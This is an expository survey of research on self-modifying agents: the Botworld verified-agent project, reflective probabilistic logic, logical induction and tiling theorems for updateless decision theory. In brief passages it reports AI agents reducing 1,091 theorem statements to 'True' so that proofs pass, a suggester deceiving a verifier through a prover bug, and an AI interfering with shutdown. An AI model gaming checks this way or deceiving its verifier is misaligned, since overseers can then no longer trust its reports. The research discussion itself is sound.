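To test model polymorphism in an agent, they needed a world simple enough to define completely in HOL. In 2014 MIRI had released Botworld, a simulated world by Soares and Fallenstein for studying self-modifying agents. Botworld is a grid of squares and walls. A square can hold any number of robots and items, and each robot contains a small computer that runs for a limited time at every step. Robots can pick up items, build other robots from parts, take them apart, and read or replace their programs.

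A player's score depends on the items carried by whatever robots are in the player's home square at the end. The original robot need not survive, so a player can do well by designing a robot that builds good successors.

Robots can respond to each other's code as well as to each other's behaviour. In one example, a second robot holds a valuable item and will bring it to the home square only if the first robot is running the smallest program that never does anything. If the first robot runs a complicated program that decides to stay idle, it gets nothing, so it has to rewrite itself into that smallest program.

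The Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* lists a grant of $36,750 for Kumar to implement toy agents that reason about their own modifications. In slides of the same title, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) describe the goal as a Botworld agent that changes itself into a provably safe agent of the same overall design. "Safe" could mean, for example, that a particular robot is never destroyed.

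The agent was to consist of a suggester and a verifier, with a default program as the fallback. In a second version of the slides, Kumar and Fallenstein have the verifier check only that the suggester's theorem has the correct form. This is enough if the theorem comes from a trustworthy kernel, because the kernel has already checked the proof.

The theorem compares two actions, and the robot will take at most one of them. The formal version of Botworld therefore includes world states with a gap where the robot's action belongs, and a function that fills the gap and computes the next state.

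### What they finished

By early 2017 the parts of the project stood as follows, according to Kumar and Fallenstein:

| Part | State |
|---|---|
| CakeML, with a verified implementation | Finished |
| Translation from HOL to CakeML | Finished |
| Candle, a self-verifying theorem prover | In progress |
| Translation from HOL4's logic to Candle | Finished |
| Library for model polymorphism | In progress |
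| Botworld in HOL | Finished |
| Design of the suggester and verifier | Finished |
| Proof that the design is correct | Partial |

The agent itself was to use Candle as its prover. Kumar and colleagues had hoped to replay their kernel's correctness proof inside that same kernel, which they thought would come closer to self-verification than any earlier prover had. *Metamath Zero* (2019) reports that self-verification was still incomplete because Candle could not handle many of the techniques in the CakeML compiler's correctness proof, which HOL4 had checked.

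Running the suggester was also difficult. The agent receives new programs as data, so the natural design would call a built-in function to execute them. CakeML had no verified function for this at the time, so Kumar and Fallenstein inserted the suggester's code directly into the agent's program.

The size of the proofs was another problem. To prove anything about the consequences of an action, the suggester needs a copy of Botworld, the definition of utility and the machinery of model polymorphism, all inside the logic that Candle uses. The program from 2015 replays every definition, and its running time grew faster than the number of definitions. Kumar and Fallenstein started work on an alternative that treats as many of the definitions as possible as axioms.

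Kumar concluded that a self-improving Botworld agent looked possible but would take more effort than he had expected. He estimated four person-years, building on more than 25 person-years of work on the prerequisites. The slides do not make clear whether the four years include the work already done on the agent.

Two years later, Creighton (2019) interviewed Kumar, who by then worked at DeepMind, for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*. Looking back, Kumar regarded a proof about several steps of self-modification as a massive undertaking. The team had built much of the infrastructure and had a better idea of what the proof and a prototype would require, but had not finished either.

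### After AI systems began to write long proofs

The project does not appear to have resumed, though other researchers have reused parts of it. *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, by Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach, builds on Kumar and colleagues' description of HOL. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) has a similar-sounding aim. It describes an agent that rewrites its own tools and methods for proving theorems. Lean checks the mathematical proofs the agent produces, which is different from checking a proof that a rewrite is safe.

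Kumar's estimate dates from a time when people had to write most of such a proof themselves. The first verified version of CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, took about three person-years. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert directing AI agents moved the verified core of a much larger version from the prover Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. Those agents had existing proofs to follow, but AI systems can also write new ones. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a single large compiler proof that an AI system wrote under a user's guidance. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), AI agents proved all 217 lemmas in a set of safety proofs for the standard libraries of the language Rust.

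Finishing the Botworld agent would therefore probably take much less human work today than Kumar estimated. People would still have to check that the theorems mean what they should. In the first audit of the compiler's translation, Wang and colleagues found 1,091 theorem statements that the agents had reduced to "True", which any prover accepts. The Botworld agent's definition of safety would need the same kind of audit.

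The verifier also has to withstand a suggester that tries to deceive it. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that allowed a malicious program to get any statement accepted as proved, even a false one (Lean, 2026).

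## Probabilities in place of proofs

A proof checker either accepts a statement or doesn't. An agent that assigns probabilities to sentences may be able to give an intermediate probability, without contradiction, to a sentence that can't consistently be called true or false. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász used this idea to find what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that a language cannot define its own truth.

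### Knowing one's own probabilities, almost

Let P(φ) be the probability that a system assigns to the sentence φ. P is coherent if we can divide a total weight of 1 among the models of a theory T so that P(φ) is the weight of the models in which φ holds. Theorems of T then have probability 1 and contradictions have probability 0. We now add a symbol for P to the language so that sentences can refer to their own probabilities.

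Ideally, P(φ) would lie between a and b exactly when the system is certain of the sentence "a < P(φ) < b". This is impossible, because the diagonal lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) were below 1, the system would be certain of "P(G) < 1" and therefore of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were 1, the system would be certain of G and therefore of "P(G) < 1", so P(G) would have to be below 1.

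Christiano's solution keeps only one direction. For all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

Under the reflection principle, if P(φ) is 0.7, the system is certain that P(φ) lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but it need not be certain that P(φ) is exactly 0.7. The principle also implies that if the system gives any positive probability to "a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b", then P(φ) does lie in that range.

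*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, tests it on a sentence W that is equivalent to "P(W) < 0.3", the claim that W is assigned a probability below 0.3.

- If P(W) were 0.2, the system would be certain that P(W) is below 0.3. That is W, so P(W) would be 1.
- If P(W) were 0.4, the system would be certain that P(W) is above 0.3. W would then be certainly false, so P(W) would be 0.
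- If P(W) is 0.3, the system is certain only that P(W) lies in every range around 0.3, such as 0.299 to 0.301. None of these statements settles W, so W can have probability 0.3.

The system then assigns probability 0.3 to "P(W) is a tiny bit below 0.3" and 0.7 to "P(W) is 0.3 or a tiny bit above". "A tiny bit" means less than any ordinary fraction, which is possible because some models with nonzero weight are nonstandard. P(W) is exactly 0.3, so W is false, but the system cannot be certain of this.

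In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, the philosopher Catrin Campbell-Moore proposes that some self-referential sentences have a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

### Why such an assignment exists

The argument for W covers only one sentence, but the principle has to hold for all sentences together. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* sketches the existence proof, which uses Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The proof takes any coherent assignment Q and interprets the symbol P as Q. It then defines f(Q) as the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b" that is true under this interpretation. We need an assignment Q that belongs to f(Q).

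For the sentence W, we can draw f as a graph. If Q(W) is below 0.3, every assignment in f(Q) gives W probability 1. If Q(W) is above 0.3, they all give it 0. If Q(W) is exactly 0.3, the correct statements leave W open, and any probability from 0 to 1 is allowed. The graph is therefore a horizontal line at 1, a vertical drop at 0.3, and a horizontal line at 0. The vertical drop crosses the diagonal, where input equals output, at 0.3. Without it, the graph would jump over the diagonal and there would be no fixed point.

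Kakutani's theorem guarantees a crossing for all sentences at once, provided that mixtures of allowed assignments are also allowed and that the graph of f contains all its limit points. The second condition depends on the margins in the reflection principle. If a sequence of assignments approaches Q, and Q(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then all assignments far enough along the sequence also give φ a probability between a and b. But an exact statement such as "P(φ) = 0.3" could be true of Q and false of every assignment in the sequence.

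### What the system cannot compute or believe

The proof shows that a suitable P exists but doesn't give a way to calculate it, and no program can. Suppose a program could find P(φ) to within 1/4 for every φ. The recursion theorem would then let us write a program D that estimates the probability of "D outputs 0", then outputs 1 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. D halts, so T can prove what D outputs, and a coherent P must give "D outputs 0" a probability of exactly 0 or 1. But D outputs 1 if that probability is 1 and outputs 0 if it is 0, which contradicts P in both cases. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) points out that coherent assignments also can't represent uncertainty about the output of a computation, because they give every theorem probability 1.

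*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers probabilities of a kind introduced by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, which fix the meaning of the arithmetical symbols and so give every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1. No arithmetical formula can define such an assignment, because "has probability 1" would then define arithmetical truth, which contradicts Tarski's theorem. The 2013 system avoids this conflict because it adds P as a new symbol and does not have to give probability 1 to every arithmetical truth.

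The system also can't be certain that it satisfies the reflection principle. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves the stronger result that it can't give any positive probability to the statement "P is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle". The proof uses a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < 1". Suppose the system gives the statement probability q > 0. The statement implies that P(G) = 1, because if P(G) were below 1, the reflection principle would make G certain. So the system gives "P(G) = 1" a probability of at least q. Since "P(G) = 1" contradicts G, P(G) is at most 1 − q. But then the reflection principle, which the system does satisfy, makes it certain that P(G) is below 1, so "P(G) = 1" has probability 0, which contradicts q > 0.

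A system can still be certain of its own coherence, but then it is also certain that it violates a principle it actually satisfies. This false belief is awkward for an agent that has to decide whether to trust a copy of itself.

A further difficulty arises when the agent chooses actions, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement illustrated. Let K be equivalent to "P(K) < 0.1", so that P(K) is 0.1. Action A yields 10 if K is false and nothing if K is true, while action B always yields 5. A seems to be worth 9, so the agent should choose it. But suppose the agent is certain to choose B. Then A has probability 0, and the reflection principle barely constrains the probability of K given A. If that conditional probability is 0.6, A appears to be worth only 4, so the agent chooses B, as it was certain to do. Someone replied that they had found similar problems, which they attributed to the principle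 being weak for actions the agent does not take.

### The button again

In 2014 Fallenstein showed that the procrastination paradox returns in this system. Suppose a different agent can press the button at each step, and let E(n) be the statement that agent n or a later agent presses it. All the agents use the same P. Agent n presses if P(E(n + 1)) is below 1, and otherwise waits.

Suppose P(E(n)) is below 1 for some n. The system then gives a positive probability to nobody pressing from step n onwards. If agent n does not press, its rule implies that P(E(n + 1)) = 1, so the system gives a positive probability to "P(E(n + 1)) = 1". By the consequence of the reflection principle, P(E(n + 1)) really is 1. But E(n + 1) implies E(n), so P(E(n)) is also 1, which contradicts the assumption.

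P(E(n)) is therefore 1 for every n, so every agent waits and nobody presses the button. The system thus assigns probability 1 to a false statement. It can do so because its information about its own probabilities is slightly imprecise. For any number below 1, such as 0.999, it is certain that P(E(n + 1)) is above that number, but it is not certain that P(E(n + 1)) is exactly 1. It can therefore predict, wrongly, that some later agent will find a probability slightly below 1 and press. The same imprecision prevents a contradiction in the case of W.

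### Oracles that answer at random

Reflective oracles, which researchers derived from Christiano's logic, apply the idea to programs. A question to the oracle consists of a program M and a number p. M can toss coins, and it can put questions to the same oracle, including questions about M itself. For programs that always halt, the rule is:

- if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes;
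- if M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers no;
- if the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Suppose M queries the oracle about whether M will output 1 with probability greater than 0.3, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If M's probability of outputting 1 were above 0.3, the oracle would always answer yes and M would never output 1. If it were below 0.3, the oracle would always answer no and M would always output 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.3, which the oracle achieves by answering yes with probability 0.7. An oracle that had to give the same answer every time would have no consistent answer.

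Two agents can use an oracle to reason about each other without an endless regress. Suppose each shows one side of a coin, and the first agent wins if the sides match while the second wins if they differ. If the first were more likely to show heads, the second would always show tails, and the first would then do better with tails. The same argument applies to any other bias, so the oracle's random answers must make each agent show heads half the time, which is the standard game-theoretic solution.

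A fixed-point argument shows that the oracle, like P, exists. No program can compute the probabilities of its answers, since M could then compute them for a question about itself and do the opposite. Agents that use the oracle also procrastinate. In *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, each agent must press a button if the probability that a later agent presses it is below 1, and may do anything otherwise. If any of these probabilities were below 1, the agent just before would press, so the only consistent values are all 1, and no agent is required to press.

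### Conclusions that new facts can overturn

Even with a P that we could calculate, trusting a successor's probabilities would differ from trusting its proofs. A proof that 2 × 6 = 12 is equally good no matter who submits it or why. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use a coin to show that the reliability of an expected utility estimate can depend on how the action came to be suggested. An action is worth 50 if a fair coin has landed heads and 10 if it has landed tails, so its expected value is 30 before anyone looks. (Their paper prints 25.) But if the suggester can see the coin and proposes the action only when it shows tails, the action is worth 10 every time it is proposed.

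Suppose the fallback is worth 20. A verifier that checks only the calculation that gives 30 finds no error and approves the proposal, which loses 10. To avoid the loss, the verifier has to treat the fact that the suggester made this proposal as evidence about the coin, which requires some assumption about how the suggester chooses proposals.

A parent agent that now gives a plan a 90 per cent chance of success should not want its successor to keep that estimate after learning that the plan will fail. It needs to trust how the successor revises its estimates. Philosophers call the relevant principle Reflection: a person's present probabilities should match their estimates of their future ones. Its defenders argue that anyone who violates it will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Critics reply, according to *Reflection introspection and book* (Zollman, 2025), that this argument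 assumes people are certain of their own probabilities. The dispute depends on whether people without that certainty are known to act reliably on the probabilities they have.

### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, improves them over time and learns to trust its own later estimates. Its probabilities may be incoherent at any finite time and become coherent only in the limit. This allows it to assign intermediate probabilities to questions it has not had time to settle. For a large n, for example, it can give a probability of about 10 per cent to "the nth digit of π is a 7", although the answer follows from the axioms.

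The algorithm treats probabilities as prices. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. If the probability of φ on day n is 0.4, anyone can buy or sell shares that day for 40 cents. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. A trader is a program that buys and sells shares based on the day's prices. It exploits the market if, under the outcomes the theorem prover has not yet ruled out, its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded.

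A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day n is at most polynomial in n. To produce such prices, the algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one large trader, with a limit on what each can lose. Every day it searches for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. A fixed-point theorem again guarantees that such prices exist, because traders' orders can change only gradually as prices change.

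Each property of the prices holds because a trader would profit if it failed. If the price of φ swung back and forth forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so every price settles down. If a program can quickly list an endless series of theorems, their prices must approach $1 even when the proofs take far longer to find. Otherwise a trader could buy each theorem cheaply and wait for its proof.

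Another trader spends 50 cents on a share in φ when the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents on a second share when it falls below 1/4, and so on. It never spends more than $1 in total, but if the price fell to 0 it would collect an unlimited number of shares. So if the theorem prover never refutes φ, the price of φ does not approach 0. Similarly, if the prover never proves φ, its price does not approach 1. The probability that an inductor working from PA assigns to PA's consistency therefore does not approach 1. But for any number of steps that a program can specify in advance, the inductor does come to assign high probability to PA producing no contradiction within that many steps.

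The market can also price self-referential sentences. For each day n, let Wₙ be the sentence "the price of Wₙ on day n is below 0.3". If the prices stayed well below 0.3, the sentences would be true and a trader could profit by buying them. If the prices stayed well above 0.3, the sentences would be false and a trader could profit by selling them. The prices therefore approach 0.3, as in Christiano's system, but here a program can calculate them.

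### What an inductor expects of its later self

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account by the same researchers, distinguishes two kinds of confidence in one's future beliefs. One is the absence of an expected change. As n grows, the price of a sentence on day n approaches the inductor's estimate of its price on a specified later day.

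An inductor's probability for φ can equal the probability it expects to assign later even if it doesn't trust its later self. Suppose it gives φ probability 1/2 and expects its later self to find out whether φ is true and then believe the opposite. The later probability will be 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false, so its expected value is still 1/2.

Trust requires roughly that, given that the later probability of φ is above p, the present probability of φ is at least p. This fails for a sentence that refers to its own later probability, such as V, defined as "the later probability of V is below 0.3". If the later probability of V is above 0.3, V is false, so the present probability of V given that condition should be 0, whereas trust would require at least 0.3. The failure occurs because the condition compares the later probability with exactly 0.3.

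Garrabrant and colleagues therefore blur the condition. Let w be a weight that is 0 if the later price is at most p and rises steadily to 1 as the price goes from p to p + δ, for some small δ. Count φ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. They prove that, as n grows, the inductor's expectations on day n come to satisfy

E(w × φ) ≥ p × E(w),

up to an error that shrinks to 0. The inductor that expected to believe the opposite of the truth violates this, because with p = 0.9 the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.45.

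We can apply this to the registers, where a correct pair pays 20 and a wrong pair costs 1000. Suppose that a suggester will propose a pair on a later day, and φ is the statement that this pair is correct. The later agent writes the pair with probability w, using p = 0.99, and otherwise leaves the registers alone. Its expected payoff is

E(w × (1020φ − 1000)),

because the bracket is 20 when φ is true and −1000 when it is false. By the inequality, this is at least (1020 × 0.99 − 1000) × E(w), or 9.8 × E(w), apart from the shrinking error. The present agent can therefore expect the later one to do no worse than the fallback without knowing which pair it will write. No step requires a proof that whatever the later agent believes is true, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

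But the guarantee is much weaker than a proof. It holds only as time goes to infinity, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that we can set every price to 0 on the 23rd day and still have a logical inductor. If that happened on the day an agent had to make an irreversible choice, the theorem would not protect the agent. The guarantee also covers only the later prices of the same market, so it does not apply to a successor that runs a different algorithm.

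The theorems are about beliefs, and a logical inductor does not choose actions or decide which questions to think about. In the register example, whether the pair is correct does not depend on whether the agent writes it. But an agent usually has to estimate the results of actions, including ones it will not take. Bets that pay out correct a market's prices, and a bet on the result of an action that never happens does little to correct them. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open whether inductors have good beliefs about such cases. The agent that chose B because it misjudged A could therefore make the same mistake with an inductor.

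### Estimates from heuristic arguments

Logical inductors learn mainly from experience, by tracking which traders make money. Mathematicians also estimate things by argument before they have a proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) illustrates this by estimating the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes x and x + 2. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we know nothing about how the primality of x is related to that of x + 2, we can treat the two as independent and multiply their probabilities. We then expect about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N, or about 5,200 for N = 1,000,000.

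If x is an odd prime, however, x + 2 is odd too, and so twice as likely to be prime. This and similar corrections raise the estimate to about 6,900. If we also account for smaller numbers being prime more often, we get about 8,250. The actual count is 8,169.

The same reasoning can fail badly. For x and x + 1, it predicts infinitely many pairs of primes, a prediction that must be revised once someone notices that one of the two numbers is always even. Christiano and colleagues want a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that handles such revisions correctly. Unlike a proof verifier, which gives no verdict on a statement until it receives a proof, a heuristic estimator always gives a best guess based on all the arguments it has received so far.

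It is easy to write a bad estimator, such as one that takes the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds on a quantity. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimate for A × B should be 1/4, but the midpoint is 1/2. The estimator also gives 1/2 to each of the other three combinations of values, so the four estimates add up to 2, when they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination must occur. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, such as respecting proofs, ignoring repeated arguments and presuming independence by default, but they knew of no estimator with all six.

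They also argue that such estimators may escape Löb's theorem. The theorem starts from a proof of □φ → φ, and nothing an agent learns later can cancel a proof. An estimator could instead presume that its own estimates are accurate, just as it presumes independence, and drop that presumption in any particular case where it is given an argument against it. The definition of a sentence like W would be such an argument. This trust has to remain an estimate, though, because an estimator that respects proofs in PA would also have to respect a proof of □φ → φ, and Löb's theorem would then supply a proof of φ.

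A suggester could still mislead an agent that had such trust. Christiano and colleagues expect that even a good estimator will sometimes give a worse estimate after seeing a valid argument. To get the agent to bet on consecutive primes, a suggester could submit the argument from their density and leave out the remark about even numbers.

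## Trust between versions of an agent that maximises expected utility

A logical inductor comes to trust its own later estimates, but it does not act on them. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which an agent that does act, by maximising expected utility, would leave its later self unchanged. They start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 remark that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities.

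Löb's theorem does not carry over when "φ is provable" is replaced with "φ has a probability above 0.9". A contradiction ⊥ has probability 0, and a system that obeys Christiano's reflection principle is certain that this probability is below 0.9. It is therefore certain of the statement "if ⊥ has a probability above 0.9, then ⊥", because the condition is false. If Löb's theorem carried over, the system would also have to be certain of ⊥, and it isn't. The last steps of Löb's proof fail because condition D3 does not hold when the system has access to its own probabilities only to within a small margin.

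The failure of Löb's theorem removes an objection to self-trust, but it does not give an agent a reason to trust its successor. Armstrong proved no result that provides such a reason. Demski and colleagues offer several such results, which they describe as mathematical sketches.

### Trust as having no reason to interfere

In the earlier constructions, a parent trusted its successor if it could accept the successor's conclusions. Demski and colleagues instead define trust by what the agent would do. An agent at one decision point trusts the agent at another if it does not prefer to modify that agent when it has the chance. This depends on which modifications are available, so an agent can trust a poor successor if every available change would make the successor worse.

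The two moments can belong to different agents. People could trust an AI system in this sense if they had no reason to want its decisions changed. An AI system that trusted people would have no reason to interfere when they decided to modify it or shut it down.

A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, where an observation includes the agent's memories. Some actions, called self-modifying, fix what the agent will do at certain other observations. Each of these has a harmless lookalike. For a robot that rewires its own circuits with a soldering iron, the lookalike is going through the same motions without changing the circuits.

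To get the effective policy, we replace a self-modifying action with its lookalike and write the actions that the modification would have forced directly into the policy. We repeat this until no self-modifying actions are left. The result has the same outward behaviour as the original policy. Demski and colleagues assume that the process always ends in a single policy, which rules out endless loops of modifications and pairs of modifications that overwrite each other.

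### Updateless decision theory

Many agents would want to change their later selves, as counterfactual mugging shows. In this problem, Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100 only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth (100 − 10)/2 = $45 on average. Once the agent has seen heads and updated its beliefs, paying would only lose it $10, so it refuses. An agent that foresaw this would modify itself before the toss so that it would pay after heads.

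Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids the conflict by evaluating every action with the probabilities the agent had at the start, its prior. A UDT agent pays the $10, as it would have wanted to before the toss. Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time:

π*(o) is the action a with the highest E(u | π*(o) = a).

Here π* is the agent's own policy, u is its utility, and E is the expected value under the prior. The later version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once:

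π* is the policy π with the highest E(u | π* = π).

Both definitions refer to themselves, since π* appears on both sides, but Demski and colleagues point out that quining resolves the circle.

An example with two buttons separates the versions. An agent presses a red or a green button, and the experimenter then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second try, and asks it to press again. The agent knows the payoffs throughout:

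| | Second press green | Second press red |
|---|---|---|
| First press green | $10 | $0 |
| First press red | $0 | $5 |

UDT 1.1 compares the four policies and presses green twice. UDT 1.0 considers each press separately. Suppose that at the first press it expects to press green at the second with probability q, whatever it presses now. Green is then worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q), so red is better if q is below 1/3. The same calculation applies at the second press, so an agent that expects itself to press red does so both times and gets $5. If the experimenter did not mention that it was the second try, the agent would make both presses after the same observation, and UDT 1.0 would choose green.

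UDT makes self-trust easier because the agent's earlier and later versions evaluate everything with the same prior and utility function. However, the agent needs a good prior. Demski's essay *Coherent Care* calls this "a real cost of UDT", since under a theory that allows updating, the agent can work from its current beliefs alone. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* adds that UDT in some senses does not learn. As late as August 2024, Demski wrote in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that he knew of no tiling theorem for it.

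### Choosing the whole policy at once

The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes only policy fairness, which means that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Under this assumption, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification.

Any self-modifying policy and its effective policy have the same effective policy, so by fairness they are equally good. The effective policy contains no self-modification, so a self-modifying policy cannot be strictly better than every policy without self-modification.

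In the button example, suppose the agent has a third option at the first press, to press green and rewire itself to press green again. This is worth $10, the same as pressing green twice without rewiring, so UDT 1.1 is indifferent between them. The theorem rules out only a strict preference for rewiring, so an agent that breaks ties carelessly could still change itself.

Some fairness assumption is necessary because an environment could reward agents for abandoning UDT. Policy fairness also excludes more ordinary reasons for an agent to rewrite itself, such as saving electricity, because the saving comes from how the agent computes its actions rather than from the actions themselves.

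Demski and colleagues do not find the theorem very satisfying. UDT 1.1 settles every choice in advance with a single calculation, so it avoids the situation that the Vingean principle describes.

### Choosing one action at a time

UDT 1.0 is a better test because it has to evaluate its present action without knowing its other choices. It needs a further assumption, which Demski and colleagues call policy coordination: if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then at every observation that policy's action must also look at least as good as the agent's actual action.

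With this assumption and policy fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did at some observation, so that its actual policy included that action. By fairness, the effective policy is just as good overall, so by coordination the effective policy's action at that observation looks at least as good as the self-modifying one. But the effective policy's action is not self-modifying, which contradicts the strict preference.

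In the button example, pressing green and rewiring is worth $10, while simply pressing green is worth $10q, so the agent strictly prefers to rewire itself unless q is exactly 1. The coordination assumption therefore holds here only if the agent is already certain that it will press green again. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good.

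### Trust in a rule instead of a choice

Their main theorem replaces that assumption with several narrower ones. Suppose the agent acts now and again later, and let w(a, b) be the expected utility if it does a now and b later. For the buttons, these are the entries in the table above. The assumptions are:

- **Limited self-modification.** A self-modifying action fixes exactly one other choice, and cannot force a further self-modification.
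- **Fine-grained fairness.** A self-modifying action is worth the same as its lookalike, given that the agent makes the forced choice anyway. Pressing green and rewiring is therefore worth w(green, green).
- **Faith in joint argmax.** Argmax is the mathematical term for the option that gives the highest value. Suppose the agent knows only that it will later take the action belonging to the best pair, without being told which action that is. It must then expect at least the highest value in the table, provided it acts well now.
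- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that UDT 1.0, choosing the later action on its own, will select the one belonging to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it will do whatever UDT 1.0 selects, though it need not know what that is.

The proof compares a self-modifying action with the best ordinary one.

1. By limited self-modification and fairness, the self-modifying action is worth some entry w(a, b), which is at most the highest entry M.
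2. By faith in joint argmax, the agent expects at least M if it acts well now and later takes the action from the best pair.
3. By action coordination, it expects the same if it later takes whatever action UDT 1.0 selects.
4. By knowledge of the decision procedure, it is certain that it will do so. The best ordinary action is therefore worth at least M, and self-modification offers no improvement.

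This agent reasons about the rule it will follow, so it can trust a choice it has not identified. Action coordination is also a more reasonable assumption than the one in an earlier version of the proof, that learning one choice never changes which other choice is best. The buttons always violate the earlier assumption, since the best response to red is red. They can satisfy action coordination, but not if the agent expects itself to press red.

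Most of the trust now comes from faith in joint argmax. Demski and colleagues compare this faith to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. In the register example, suppose an agent without this faith knows that 2 and 6 are worth 20, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its later maximisation will produce a wrong pair, which is worth −1000. It expects 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 1000 = 9.8 from its later self, so it will rewire itself to write 2 and 6 if it can, because that is worth 20.

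The assumptions are also in tension. If an agent that knows its decision procedure could work out what the procedure selects, it would give every other action probability 0. The expected utility of an action with probability 0 is undefined, so the agent could no longer compare its options. The definitions therefore suit an agent that does not yet know its own policy, but faith in joint argmax requires the agent's valuations to be as good as if it knew that policy.

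The proof also contains expected values of statements about expected values, and ordinary probability theory doesn't cover these. Christiano's probabilistic logic does, but no program can compute its probabilities. Demski and colleagues would prefer to use logical inductors, but their early prices can be almost arbitrary, and a UDT agent would keep using those prices as its prior even after it had computed better ones.

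A variant of counterfactual mugging suggests how such an agent ought to behave. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega shows the agent some practice tosses. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, UDT 1.1 uses them to estimate the probability of heads and pays only if the estimate is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, UDT 1.1 ignores them and pays. It therefore learns from evidence when doing so raises its expected utility. Demski and colleagues want an agent that treats the results of its computations in the same way, but they have only conjectures about how to build one.

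### Small errors in self-knowledge

In 2026, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxed the strongest assumption. The agent may now expect its later choice to be worth up to ε less than the highest value in the table. The rest of the proof is unchanged and uses this gap only once, so no self-modifying action can be more than ε better than the best ordinary one. In the register example, ε is 20 − 9.8 = 10.2, which is exactly how much the agent gains by rewiring itself.

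The paper also allows errors in action coordination and in the agent's knowledge of its procedure. Each of these assumptions lets the proof replace one condition with another, such as "I take the action from the best pair" with "I take the action UDT 1.0 selects". With utilities between 0 and 1, the expected values under two such conditions differ by at most the probability that the second is false given the first, plus the probability that the first is false given the second. If each of these probabilities is 1 per cent, each replacement changes the expected value by at most 0.02. Adding the two replacements to a gap of 0.05 in faith in joint argmax gives a total of 0.09.

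Errors that add up this way are easy to control, but the bound can still be too loose to be useful. Payoffs in the register example run from −1000 to 20, so 0.09 of the range is about 92, more than four times the payoff for a correct pair.

The paper therefore considers an agent that faces the same decision repeatedly and learns from the payoffs, using a model of learning that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer published in 2023. Under further conditions, the agent's average preference for self-modification shrinks to 0. An average can shrink to 0 even if errors never stop, so an agent that misjudged rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would satisfy the theorem. A single misjudgement could be enough for the agent to make a change that it cannot reverse.

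One condition of the theorem is that the agent's beliefs about its later choice do not depend on what it does now. Suppose action A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 0.8 if the agent later does C, and A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.1 if it later does D. If the agent expects to do D after A and C after B, it values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8 and chooses B, even though A is better by 0.1 in both cases. The theorem also requires that one present action be best whatever the agent does later. The button example, which showed why UDT 1.0 needs a coordination assumption, does not meet this condition, so the theorem does not cover it.

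The paper offers two ways to do without independent beliefs. In one, the agent uses its own estimates to check that its current action is best for every later choice. This check can confine the agent to situations that do not include the best policy, and it again excludes the buttons.

The other requires the agent to explore, trying every pair of actions infinitely often but less and less frequently. Because of fairness, the agent can find out what rewiring itself is worth by trying the matching pair of ordinary actions instead. Exploration had been an obstacle in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, whose argument relied on the agent always taking the action it rated highest. In the newer proof, the exploratory rounds become too rare to affect the average.

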